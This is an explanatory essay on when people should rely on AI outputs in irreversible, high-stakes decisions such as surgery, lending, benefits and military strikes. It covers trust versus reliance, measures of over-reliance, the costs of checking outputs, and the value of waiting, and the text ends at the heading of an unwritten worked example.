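# When to trust AI outputs in irreversible, high-stakes decisions

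## What it means to trust an AI output

Hospitals, lenders, public authorities and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to treat, whom to pay and what to attack. An AI output is anything such a system gives a decision-maker: a score, label, ranking, prediction, summary or recommended action. Some of the actions that follow cannot be reversed. Suppose a scan shows a mass on a patient's kidney, and software labels it "probably malignant". A surgeon has to decide whether to remove the kidney without knowing whether the label is right. If the surgeon operates and the mass proves harmless, the patient has permanently lost a kidney for no benefit. If the surgeon waits and the mass is malignant, the cancer may spread.

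Stakes are high when a wrong decision does great harm. An act is irreversible to the degree that nobody can undo it in useful time and with reasonable effort and expense. A bank that wrongly refuses a family a mortgage does serious harm, but it can often repair that harm by reopening the file. Deleting the only copy of an old newsletter is irreversible, though the loss is trivial.

### From output to act

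In the kidney case, the data are measurements that a scanner turns into images. A model fitted to earlier scans with known diagnoses computes the probability that the mass is malignant. The display simplifies that number, perhaps to a coloured outline and a word or two, and this can lose information. For example, 0.62 and 0.97 might both appear as "probably malignant". A radiologist reads the images with the outline in view and writes a report. The surgeon reads the report, discusses it with the patient and operates. The surgeon may be relying on the AI without ever having seen its output, because the outline has already shaped the radiologist's wording.

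A lender's path from data to decision is shorter. The model estimates the chance of default from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, the screen shows a score, and a loan officer grants or refuses the loan. A benefits office can use a similar score to pick out claims for investigation. The software can also make the final decision. When it refuses every application below a cut-off and no official looks at the file, the refusal is an automated decision. A person chose the cut-off for a class of applicants, but no one decided this applicant's case individually.

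Armed forces divide the work of a strike in different ways, but a common sequence is to identify, nominate, vet, approve and attack. Staff identify a possible target from satellite or drone images, intercepted signals and older records, and a model may mark a building as a command post or a phone's owner as a probable fighter. Someone nominates the target by adding it to a list with the reasons for attacking it, and software may rank the list. Analysts then vet the nomination by checking whether the intelligence supports it, whether that intelligence is current and who else is at the site. A language model may summarise the file for them. A commander approves or rejects the attack, perhaps after seeing software estimates of the likely damage. If the attack is approved, a crew carries it out. If people at the later stages rely on paperwork from the earlier ones, a mistaken identification will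 go uncorrected unless someone rechecks the original images and records.

In that sequence the AI is a decision support system, whose outputs inform a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The last human decision is to activate it at a certain time and place, and whoever does so accepts in advance every output the weapon will act on. Either system could use the same image classifier.

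People seem more reluctant to delegate to an AI than to consult one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people in Britain and the United States a choice of AI advisors for everyday dilemmas about work and family. Participants rejected every advisor in 12% of choices when the task was to consult one, and in 38% when the advisor would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and had no real consequences, so the figures suggest the direction of the difference but provide little evidence about surgeons or commanders.

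### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on an output, which an observer can see. Trust is an attitude of accepting that one is vulnerable if the output is wrong. Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for the task and setting in which someone uses it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) argues that there is no trust without risk. For example, a loan officer can trust a credit score only if a default would hurt and the officer understands that the score might be wrong. The paper also argues that people trust a system to do something specific, called a contract, and that anyone who discusses trust in AI should state the contract. On that view, a hospital could sensibly trust its scan software to find tumours in adults but not in children.

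Some philosophers think people can only rely on machines, not trust them. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes their argument that genuine trust involves the possibility of betrayal, and a car cannot betray its driver. This objection does not rule out the thinner sense of trust, which does not require goodwill from the machine. A surgeon who operates because of a label is exposed to its errors whether or not software can betray anyone.

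The three things can easily occur separately in practice. An official with four hundred claims to clear by Friday may follow a risk score she thinks is poor because the office has given her nothing else to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure these concepts, also note that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. A surgeon may trust the scan software completely but still not act on its label, because the hospital requires a biopsy first. Staff may avoid using an accurate system because they remember one week when it performed badly.

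People can also trust a system for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Jacovi and Miller imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Well-funded developers tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the model may well be accurate and the user may never be harmed. The trust is still unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense, because it would not change if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. One could test for this by measuring people's trust before and after making the model better or worse. If their trust does not change, the model's quality did not cause it.

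Whether a system is fit for a task is also a separate question from whose interests the task serves. Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer that sets premiums using a system, certified by independent agencies, that scores people's risk of future illness. They argue that a customer might still be right to distrust the system, because the insurer would gain from overestimating risk even if it never does. It can therefore be reasonable for the insurer to trust a score and for the customer to distrust it. This matters a good deal for irreversible decisions, because the person who relies on the output is often not the person who suffers if it is wrong.

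Trust affects whether people accept an AI's output. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed synthetic patients with a simulated assistant and rated their trust in it after every case. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The groups were small, with 20 doctors per condition, but the result is informative because the assistant's underlying accuracy stayed at about 71% while the doctors' trust in it rose and fell. The doctors were 74% accurate on their own.

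### When reliance is appropriate

Experiments commonly grade reliance by the result, which gives four cases.

| | The person follows the output | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The table judges reliance by whether the output turned out to be correct, but the surgeon has to decide before knowing that. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and rejects it. Suppose two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and the system predicts repayment for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the table, the lender was right to rely on the first output and wrong to rely on the second, although nothing distinguished them. Or suppose people are right 60% of the time at some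 task and a system is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the system and encounters a rare failure has still acted reasonably. The paper instead proposes strategy-graded reliance, under which following an output is appropriate when one could expect the system to do better than the person.

By the same reasoning, some reliance that turns out well is still unjustified. Suppose a commander approves a strike because a model has marked a building as an arms depot, but nobody has tested the model on buildings in that region or looked at recent images. The building does turn out to be full of arms, so this is appropriate reliance according to the table. Yet the commander would have had the same grounds for striking a grain store that the model had wrongly marked as an arms depot.

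Appropriate reliance means relying on an output when, and only when, this is warranted, judged by what the person could have known at the time. This standard is stricter than judging by what the person actually knew, because someone who skipped an easy check isn't excused by not knowing what it would have shown. However, checking does take time and effort.

Fok's rule needs a correction before it can be applied to irreversible medical or military decisions. It favours whichever of the system and the person is more likely to be right. If a model recognises arms depots correctly eight times in ten and analysts manage six, the rule favours the model. But that isn't enough to justify an attack based on the model's label, because there is a two in ten chance of hitting something else and the commander could also hold off or look again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*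 (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what these decisions need because it scores them by their payoffs, so a wrong attack can count for more than a missed one. However, its decision-maker still chooses only between the person's answer and the system's, with no separate option to hold off or look again.

Relying on one output also differs from adopting a policy of relying on a system. A hospital that sends every flagged scan for a second reading has adopted a policy, and the system's good past record may be enough to justify it. Fok points out that a policy based on the record alone cannot do better than the person or the system, whichever is more accurate. To improve on that, people have to know something about when the system fails. Photographers leave a camera's automatic exposure on most of the time and override it in snow. A doctor who knows that a test almost never gives false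 positives can accept its positive results and scrutinise the negative ones.

Different outputs of one system can therefore deserve different treatment. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives the example of a device that tells friendly soldiers from enemies, where relying on "friendly" differs from relying on "unknown". A soldier who acts on "friendly" holds fire. "Unknown" doesn't identify anyone, so a soldier who fires because of it treats missing information as a finding. It helps to know how reliable such a device is, and this knowledge can also affect how people use it. In a 2008 experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not, as reported in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023).

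### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual experiment a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI output and answers again. Researchers need the initial answer because agreement is not reliance, a point that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes against simpler measures. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI tool. If a participant had already settled on influenza and the tool's output was also influenza, nobody could say whether the final answer owed anything to the tool. So they counted only cases in which exactly one of the two, the participant's first answer or the output, was right. Two rates come out of this:

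- relative AI reliance = right outputs adopted ÷ (right outputs adopted + right outputs refused)
- relative self-reliance = wrong outputs refused ÷ (wrong outputs refused + wrong outputs adopted)

Both equal 1 for a person who always switches when the output is better and never when it is worse. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the first rate by the share of wrong outputs that people adopted. A ratio of 1 would mean that people adopted wrong outputs as readily as right ones.

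People can score higher on appropriate reliance without getting better at judging an AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when the display gave separate advice for each type of input and added explanations. The score rose because participants followed the AI more often, but they got no better at telling its good advice from its bad. If the AI had been wrong more often than right, following it more often would have lowered the score.

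Guo and colleagues separate how much a person relies on a system from how well the person can tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the system's answer when it differs from the person's own. In an invented example, a person and a system disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 70 of them. The person switches to the system's answer in 80 cases, with no sense of which outputs are wrong. On average, the person follows 24 wrong outputs and rejects 14 right ones, which leaves 62 correct answers. Over-reliance causes more of the errors, yet the person would have had 70 correct answers by following the system every time. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published experiments, where people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, which looks like too little reliance, but lose most of their points by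 accepting wrong outputs, which looks like too much.

Their remedy is to compare the participant with a perfectly rational person who has the same information. If the 100 cases contained enough clues to tell good outputs from bad, that person would follow exactly 70 and get every case right. If forced to follow 80, the rational person would still get 90 right. Of the participant's 38 wrong answers, 10 therefore come from relying too often and 28 from choosing the wrong outputs to follow. If the cases contained no clues, the rational person would follow all 100 outputs, and the participant's 80 would be too few. So we can't judge whether someone relied on the AI too much or too little without knowing what information was available to them.

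Good reliance does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok imagines an AI that is right only 10% of the time but shows its users exactly when it is right. If two people who are 80% and 50% accurate on their own follow the AI only in those cases, their accuracy rises to 82% and 55%.

All of these measures require knowing the correct answer. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed mostly used classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, and 20 of them recruited novices. Srinivasan and Thomason told the doctors in their study the correct diagnosis after every case. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the correct answer for only some decisions. A pathologist can examine a kidney once it has been removed. A lender learns whether the loans it granted were repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. After a strike, the evidence may be buried where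 the attacker cannot go, and the people who knew what the building was may be dead.

The initial judgement can be missing too. Guo and colleagues assume that the person has a view of the case before consulting the AI. When a model proposes a building as a target from thousands of images, no analyst has already formed a view of that building, so their reliance level cannot be calculated. An armed force could restore the missing step by having an analyst assess the raw images before seeing the label. Without this or a similar step, it cannot distinguish its staff's reliance on the software from agreement they would have reached anyway.

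## When relying on an AI lowers the cost of deciding

Having an analyst assess the raw images before seeing a model's label uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save. Whether this is worth doing depends on how long it takes and how much harm a wrong label could cause. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) offers a general way to weigh the two, though it is about people and institutions, not AI.

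### Decision costs and error costs

A decision cost is the time, money, attention and delay spent in reaching a decision. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also count anxiety, boredom and guilt. The error cost is the harm done when the decision is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. In their account, rational people try to minimize the sum of the two. If decision costs were zero, the best policy would be to judge every case on its merits. But they aren't, so a benefits office that spends a week on each claim can make almost no mistakes and still serve claimants worse than one that spends an hour.

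A second-order decision is a choice made in advance about how to avoid or simplify a whole class of later decisions. Adopting a rule and delegating are two examples. Rules take a lot of thought beforehand and very little when they are used, which suits an army whose junior staff change constantly. Delegating usually takes the delegator little thought at either point, because it moves the work to the delegate, which Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe as "exporting" the burden.

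A hospital that lets software sort its scans has made a second-order decision. In some ways this is closer to adopting a rule than to delegating. Like people who write rules, developers do most of the work in advance, by collecting data and fitting the model, and each later output takes almost no effort. Rules also cause mistakes because they allow no exceptions for unforeseen cases. Similarly, a model that confuses one kind of harmless cyst with a tumour will tend to do so on every scan that shows such a cyst. The hospital could instead treat the software's label as what Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call a presumption, and accept it unless a radiologist saw something that contradicted it. This would take some of the radiologist's time but should prevent some mistakes.

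Delegation makes most sense when a trustworthy delegate is available and the delegator would find the decision burdensome or would probably get it wrong. Finding such a delegate takes effort, sometimes as much as delegating saves. For software, this includes testing it before adoption. The delegator also has to guard against serious mistakes, for example by keeping the delegate as an adviser instead of granting it "final and irreversible powers of choice". A decision support system is formally an adviser, but if a commander approves everything it recommends, the arrangement works like full delegation.

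Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also warn that people sometimes delegate to escape blame. For example, a legislature may pass a vague standard so that an agency has to make the unpopular choices. An official could use a risk score in the same way. Because Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit count the burden of responsibility as a decision cost, this would lower the official's decision cost without improving the decision.

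### Three policies for using an output

Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss L, and an AI system's outputs are wrong with probability p. A decision-maker could follow one of three policies, and each has an expected cost per decision:

- accept the output unchecked: pL
- check the output, then act on it if it passes: c + p(1 − d)L
- decide independently of the AI: h + qL

Here c is the verification cost, the part of the decision cost spent on checking, and d is the share of wrong outputs that the check catches. Independent work costs h and goes wrong with probability q. The formulas leave out correct outputs that the check rejects.

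Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time. A check costs 50 and catches 80% of errors. Independent work costs 400 and is wrong 0.1% of the time. The expected costs are as follows, with the lowest in bold.

| Loss if wrong (L) | Accept unchecked | Check | Decide independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **20** | 54 | 401 |
| 10,000 | 200 | **90** | 410 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | **450** | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 4,050 | **1,400** |

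The check reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, so it is worth its cost once 1.6% of L is more than 50, which happens at L = 3,125. Independent work costs 350 more than the check and reduces the error rate from 0.4% to 0.1%, so it is worth the extra cost once 0.3% of L is more than 350, which happens at about L = 116,700. Accepting is therefore cheapest when L is below 3,125, checking is cheapest between the two thresholds, and independent work is cheapest above the second.

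In this example, relying on the AI always lowers decision costs, because the decision-maker spends 50 or nothing instead of 400, but it can raise total costs. When L is a million, accepting the output unchecked saves 400 in work but adds 19,000 in expected harm.

The upper threshold can be measured in working time as well as money. It is about 290 times the cost of independent work, so if an independent assessment of a target takes an analyst one day, the threshold is about 290 working days. Few people would want to put a figure on the death of a family in a wrongly chosen house, but they don't need one to conclude that it is a greater loss than 290 days of work.

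*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a more detailed model, in which the worker also chooses how thoroughly to check. A light check finds the obvious errors. Deeper checks involve recomputing the result, comparing it with outside sources or asking an expert, and each further step may cost more than the last. In one of the paper's sample cost functions, the final bit of checking costs twice as much as the first. A higher L can therefore justify a deeper check before it justifies abandoning the AI.

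The model also includes the cost of redoing the task whenever a check finds an error. In the example above, this adds 2% × 80% × 400 = 6.4 to the average cost of checking, which moves the two thresholds to 3,525 and about 114,500. The change is small because errors are rare. If the system were wrong in a third of cases, redoing the work would add more to the average cost than the checks would.

All of these thresholds depend on p, which someone has to estimate from evidence about the system. The three policies also leave out the option of postponing the decision, which can be valuable when the act is irreversible.

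### What makes an output cheap to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Fok uses the example of a maze. If software only reports that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the software also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. For many problems in computer science, finding a solution may take exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick.

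Even in the maze, the check can confirm that there is a way out but can't rule one out. If the software's path crosses a wall, the software made a mistake, but there may still be another way out. The check is also much less useful if the maze has three exits and the software has to pick the nearest, because the person would need to see the shortest paths to the other two as well. A strike planner has a similar problem if software recommends one of three weapons as the least harmful to civilians but shows an estimate only for that one.

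Fok used this idea to explain why AI explanations often fail to improve decisions, classifying 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok sorted the tasks after their results were published, so this was not a blind test of the theory.

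*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies, with 731 participants in total, that tested how effort and reward affect over-reliance. People solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. In easy mazes, they accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-reliance, because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to read reduced it further, and so did paying people more for correct answers. This suggests that people who accept wrong outputs aren't always careless and may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. But they base that decision on their own effort and reward, which may have little to do with the size of L for someone else.

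More recent work shows how hard it is to get the same benefit outside mazes. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reports experiments in which lay users over-relied on the AI more as decisions became harder and as they used it repeatedly. In one experiment, explanations showing which features of a case influenced the AI reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Explanations can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, found signs of this with explanations by analogy and with conversational interfaces, and reports that it can lead to over-reliance.

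As a remedy, Zhang proposes changing what the AI provides. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, observe that many tools give users a finished solution to accept, reject or edit. When Zhang studied how pilots choose an airport for a diverted flight, the more promising design helped them throughout the process and introduced recommendations only towards the end. By then a pilot knows the weather, the fuel and the runways, so checking a recommendation takes less extra work. But the pilot has already spent time learning these things, so this design saves less of the work of deciding than an instant answer appears to.

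AI outputs are easiest to check when they come with something that can confirm them, such as a proof, a test or a source. A computer can check a formal proof line by line. A programmer can run a test on code, although passing it rules out only the faults that the test covers. If a summary of an intelligence file says that a witness saw trucks on 4 May and links to the statement, an officer can read the statement. This shows whether the summary is faithful to the file, but not whether the witness was right.

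Nobody can compare a forecast with the outcome until the outcome has happened. Until then, a loan officer who wants to check a prediction of default has to study the applicant's finances, which is the work the prediction was supposed to replace. Intentions are also hard to check. A drone image may show a man carrying a long object into a building but not what he means to do there. Under the rule of proportionality, the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander can check the estimates of harm and advantage but has no reference answer for what counts as excessive. Fok notes that psychologists call tasks like this judgmental, in contrast to tasks with a demonstrably correct answer.

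If checking costs as much as independent work and catches fewer errors, it is never the cheapest policy. In the numerical example, the choice is then between accepting the AI's output and deciding independently, and the threshold is about 21,050. This assumes that independent work is more accurate than the AI. For many forecasts it may not be, and then the only low-cost way to remove the remaining risk is to avoid acting on the forecast.

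Most outputs contain several claims, some much easier to check than others. If a model flags a building as an arms depot, an analyst can quickly confirm the coordinates and the date of the image, but finding out what is inside takes much longer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from genetics, where a candidate stretch of DNA can pass several quick checks and fail only on a longer scan. A target file can likewise pass the quick checks and still be wrong about what the building contains. An organisation that records only whether someone "checked" the file would not know whether anyone had investigated the contents.

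### Where the saved costs go

Delegating a task to software often moves some of the work to whoever has to deal with the outputs, much as delegating to a person moves the work to the delegate. With software, though, the work can seem to have disappeared.

Software development provides the best measurements, because companies record who wrote a change, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

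The developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This helps separate the effect of AI from company-wide changes, though developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use, and other methods gave smaller figures. The increase doesn't seem to have come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

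Review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

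He and colleagues conclude that human attention becomes the bottleneck when AI makes code easy to write. The company got around this mainly by automating review, and the share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

It is less clear whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Bug fixes rose faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these repaired old code or new AI-written code. The missing reviews may not have been catching many serious faults, or the faults may take longer to appear. Neither measure picks up every defect or shows how hard the code will be to maintain. An approval without comment may also come from a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong. The study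 covers one company, with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so its figures may not apply elsewhere.

Evidence on how often people review AI-written code in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors produced much of it. In another sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without any explicit review.

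Cutting back on review is more dangerous for an armed force choosing targets than for a company changing its code, because the company can usually undo a faulty change and the armed force cannot undo a strike. Suppose analysts have a total of forty hours a day to vet twenty nominated targets, which gives them two hours for each. If a model raises the number of nominations to 200, they have twelve minutes for each. Even if the error rate stays at 2%, the expected number of wrong nominations rises from 0.4 to 4 a day. Each nomination takes less work, but the total harm could rise because there are more of them.

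The analysts could use a second AI to check the first. In the earlier example, an automated check that costs 1 and catches 30% of errors would be worthwhile once L exceeds about 170, and it would be cheaper overall than the human check until L reaches 4,900. So cheap, weak checks make sense when little is at stake. But it is hard to know how many errors they catch. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model checking its own work cannot detect the errors it makes consistently. If two models learned from the same mislabelled images of warehouses, the second may well approve the first one's mistakes.

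Spending more on automated checks doesn't always help. *Sherlock* (2025) compared several ways of checking AI output and found that a more expensive check could be no more accurate than a cheaper one, and in some cases made the results worse. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) found that using a larger model to check a smaller one's answers was good value on simpler question sets but had almost no benefit for its cost on medical ones. The models in that experiment were small, so the medical result may not hold for newer systems.

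Verification can also take more work in total because several people have to repeat it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where an author sets out an argument once and every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If an AI summary of a target file leaves out its sources, five officers may each have to search the file for the same statement. Linking the sources once would save all of them time. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that checking an answer is also slower and more expensive where internet access is unreliable, mobile data is costly and local reference material is scarce. A rural clinic may therefore have a much higher c than a city hospital that uses the same software.

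If nobody checks the AI's output, part of the burden may fall on the people affected by the decision. A benefits office that suspends payments based on a risk score saves its staff an hour per claim, but a wrongly flagged claimant may spend weeks gathering documents and borrowing money for rent. The office's budget does not include the claimant's lost time or debt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the incentive to skip checks will grow as automation gets cheaper while verification still depends on scarce experts and slow feedback. It predicts that organisations will often deploy unverified systems instead of slowing down, causing hidden risks to build up. The paper's model is theoretical, and the company that He and colleagues studied fits it only in part. Human review declined there, but a great deal of automated review replaced it, and the expected harm had not shown up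 in the available measures.

### The cost of refusing a reliable output

Relying on AI can be the better choice even when a lot is at stake, because independent work only has an advantage at high stakes if it is more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that found diagnostic error rates in medicine of around 10–15%, with three quarters of the errors due to cognitive factors. If q is 10% and p is 2%, deciding independently costs more than accepting the AI's output at every value of L, and the gap widens as L grows. A hospital with those error rates that insisted on unaided diagnosis in its most serious cases would harm more patients than it protected. Survey averages can't establish that any particular hospital is in this position, because the comparison is only valid if the doctors and the software face the same kinds of cases.

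The harm from delay can exceed the cost of the staff time. The crew of a warship may have three minutes to decide whether a fast-moving object on the radar is a missile. An independent analysis that takes ten minutes is useless to them, and any check has to be fast. If delay added an average of 5,000 to the cost of independent work in the earlier example, checking would remain the cheapest policy until L reached about 1.78 million. But this argument applies only when there is a real deadline. A warehouse that has stood for years will often still be there tomorrow, so a commander gains very little by accepting a label unchecked to save an afternoon.

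Checks also reject some correct outputs. When L is 10,000 in the example, checking costs 110 less than accepting the output unchecked. If the check rejects 3% of correct outputs, it costs more than it saves when each of those rejections causes a loss of more than about 3,740, perhaps because a patient's treatment starts too late.

Some evidence suggests that experts refuse good advice. An index entry for *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with 223 dermatologists, gives an average relative AI reliance (the rate of adopting right outputs) of only 10%, compared with self-reliance of 86%. Making people think harder may not solve the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures such as a forced wait before the AI's explanation appeared led people to accept fewer wrong outputs,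 but also fewer right ones.

Careful people can also run out of attention. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit use Hamlet as an example of someone who deliberates at length before and at the moment of choice, and they list paralysis as the likely result. Analysts who must scrutinize 200 nominations equally are more likely to tire and start skimming. If 180 of the nominations are only for another drone flight over a site and the other 20 are for an attack, the analysts could accept most of the 180 after an automated check. They would then have nearly two hours for each proposed attack, about as long as they had before they used the model.

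## How irreversibility changes the choice

An air force that sends a drone over the wrong site can send it elsewhere tomorrow, but it cannot take back an attack. Irreversibility makes the loss from a mistake larger, and it also means that whatever the commander learns about the site afterwards comes too late to use. The comparison of accepting, checking and deciding independently included only the larger loss.

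### Degrees and kinds of irreversibility

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that for many harms it is useful to ask how much it would cost to reverse them. A country can often restore a lost forest at great expense, but it cannot bring back 200 people killed by air pollution.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends on time as well as cost. A benefits office can restart a wrongly suspended payment in an afternoon, but if it takes six weeks to notice the mistake, the claimant's landlord may already have started an eviction. An act is reversible in practice only if someone discovers the mistake while it can still be undone. The same suspension is therefore more reversible in an office that hears appeals within days than in one that takes months.

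It also matters whether the person harmed gets back what they lost. An employer can reinstate a wrongly dismissed worker with back pay, which nearly restores the worker's position. A hospital that has removed a healthy kidney can only compensate the patient. Sunstein calls some losses incommensurable, meaning that they differ in kind from money, but not that they are infinitely valuable. People put a price on such losses, or at least on the risk of them. So incommensurability doesn't determine how much caution a loss deserves, but it means that even a generous payment leaves part of the harm in place.

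Acts can be hard to undo for physical, practical or institutional reasons. Death and amputation are physically irreversible. Publishing a patient's medical records is irreversible for practical reasons. Everyone with a copy could in theory delete it, but nobody can find them all. A decision becomes institutionally irreversible when the rules make it final or when other people have already acted on it. A court may overturn a conviction years later, after the defendant has lost a job and a home.

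Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, points out that purely digital acts can be institutionally irreversible, such as a judge publishing a sentence, a trader executing a position or a moderator removing a post during a political crisis. Each takes a few keystrokes, but the consequences spread through courts, markets or public debate. These acts differ in how far they can be undone. An appeal court can shorten a sentence that the prisoner has only begun to serve, and a trader can often sell a bad position at a loss, but restoring the post after the crisis can't undo the effects of removing it.

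Some acts are easy to reverse one at a time but not in large numbers. A benefits office can correct one wrong suspension quickly, but if software wrongly suspends 30,000 payments overnight, the appeals staff may need years. One hospital that replaces its second reader of scans with software can hire the reader back, but if every hospital does the same for fifteen years, there may be few trained readers left to hire. Greenhouse gases build up in a similar way, and Sunstein notes that their concentration can keep rising even while yearly emissions fall. In such cases, there may never be a single decision that looks irreversible, so an organisation has to assess its policy of relying on the software as well as the individual outputs.

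### The value of waiting

People often make an effort to keep a choice open. Sunstein suggests that if divorce were difficult, couples would do far more to preserve their flexibility before marrying. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the value of such flexibility, using the example of an authority that must either preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging, without yet knowing the costs and benefits of each.

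A later paper by one of the two economists, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. If the authority develops the land now, the land stays developed in both periods. If it preserves the land now, it chooses again in the second period, by which time it knows what each use is worth. An authority that ignores this prospect compares the average benefit of developing with the average benefit of preserving. An authority that takes it into account expects to pick the better use in whichever future comes about. The difference between the two calculations is the value of waiting, which economists call quasi-option value:

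value of waiting = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and E means the average over all possible futures. The value is never negative, because choosing after learning is at least as good on average as choosing before. It is zero if the same use is better in every possible future, because the information would never change the decision. These results hold even if the authority does not dislike risk, because they depend only on averages.

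The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in 1974. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to amputate or attack, and less general for choices about how much of something to do.

Two decades later, Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* applied the idea to firms. In the simplest version, a firm is deciding whether to build a factory, and it can't get the money back once it has built. The price of the product will go up or down next year and then stay there. If the firm builds now, it earns an extra year's income, but the factory may never pay for itself if the price falls. If it waits, it can see the new price first and build only if the factory is worthwhile. An investment that looks profitable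 on average may therefore be worth postponing.

All of these models assume that useful information will arrive. In Arrow and Fisher's basic model, it arrives simply because time passes, and it removes all the uncertainty before the second decision. Henry's planners also expect to know more by the time they choose again. Dixit and Pindyck's firm learns the price by watching the market and can still build a year later. Fisher states that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

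These assumptions fit some uses of AI better than others. A commander who waits a day for new drone images will probably learn something, but rerunning the same model on the same images will mostly produce the same label. Unlike a forest, a target may also move during the wait. Sometimes people can learn only by acting. A doctor may not know whether a patient tolerates a drug until the patient has taken some, in which case a small first dose is more useful than another week of waiting.

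### A worked example

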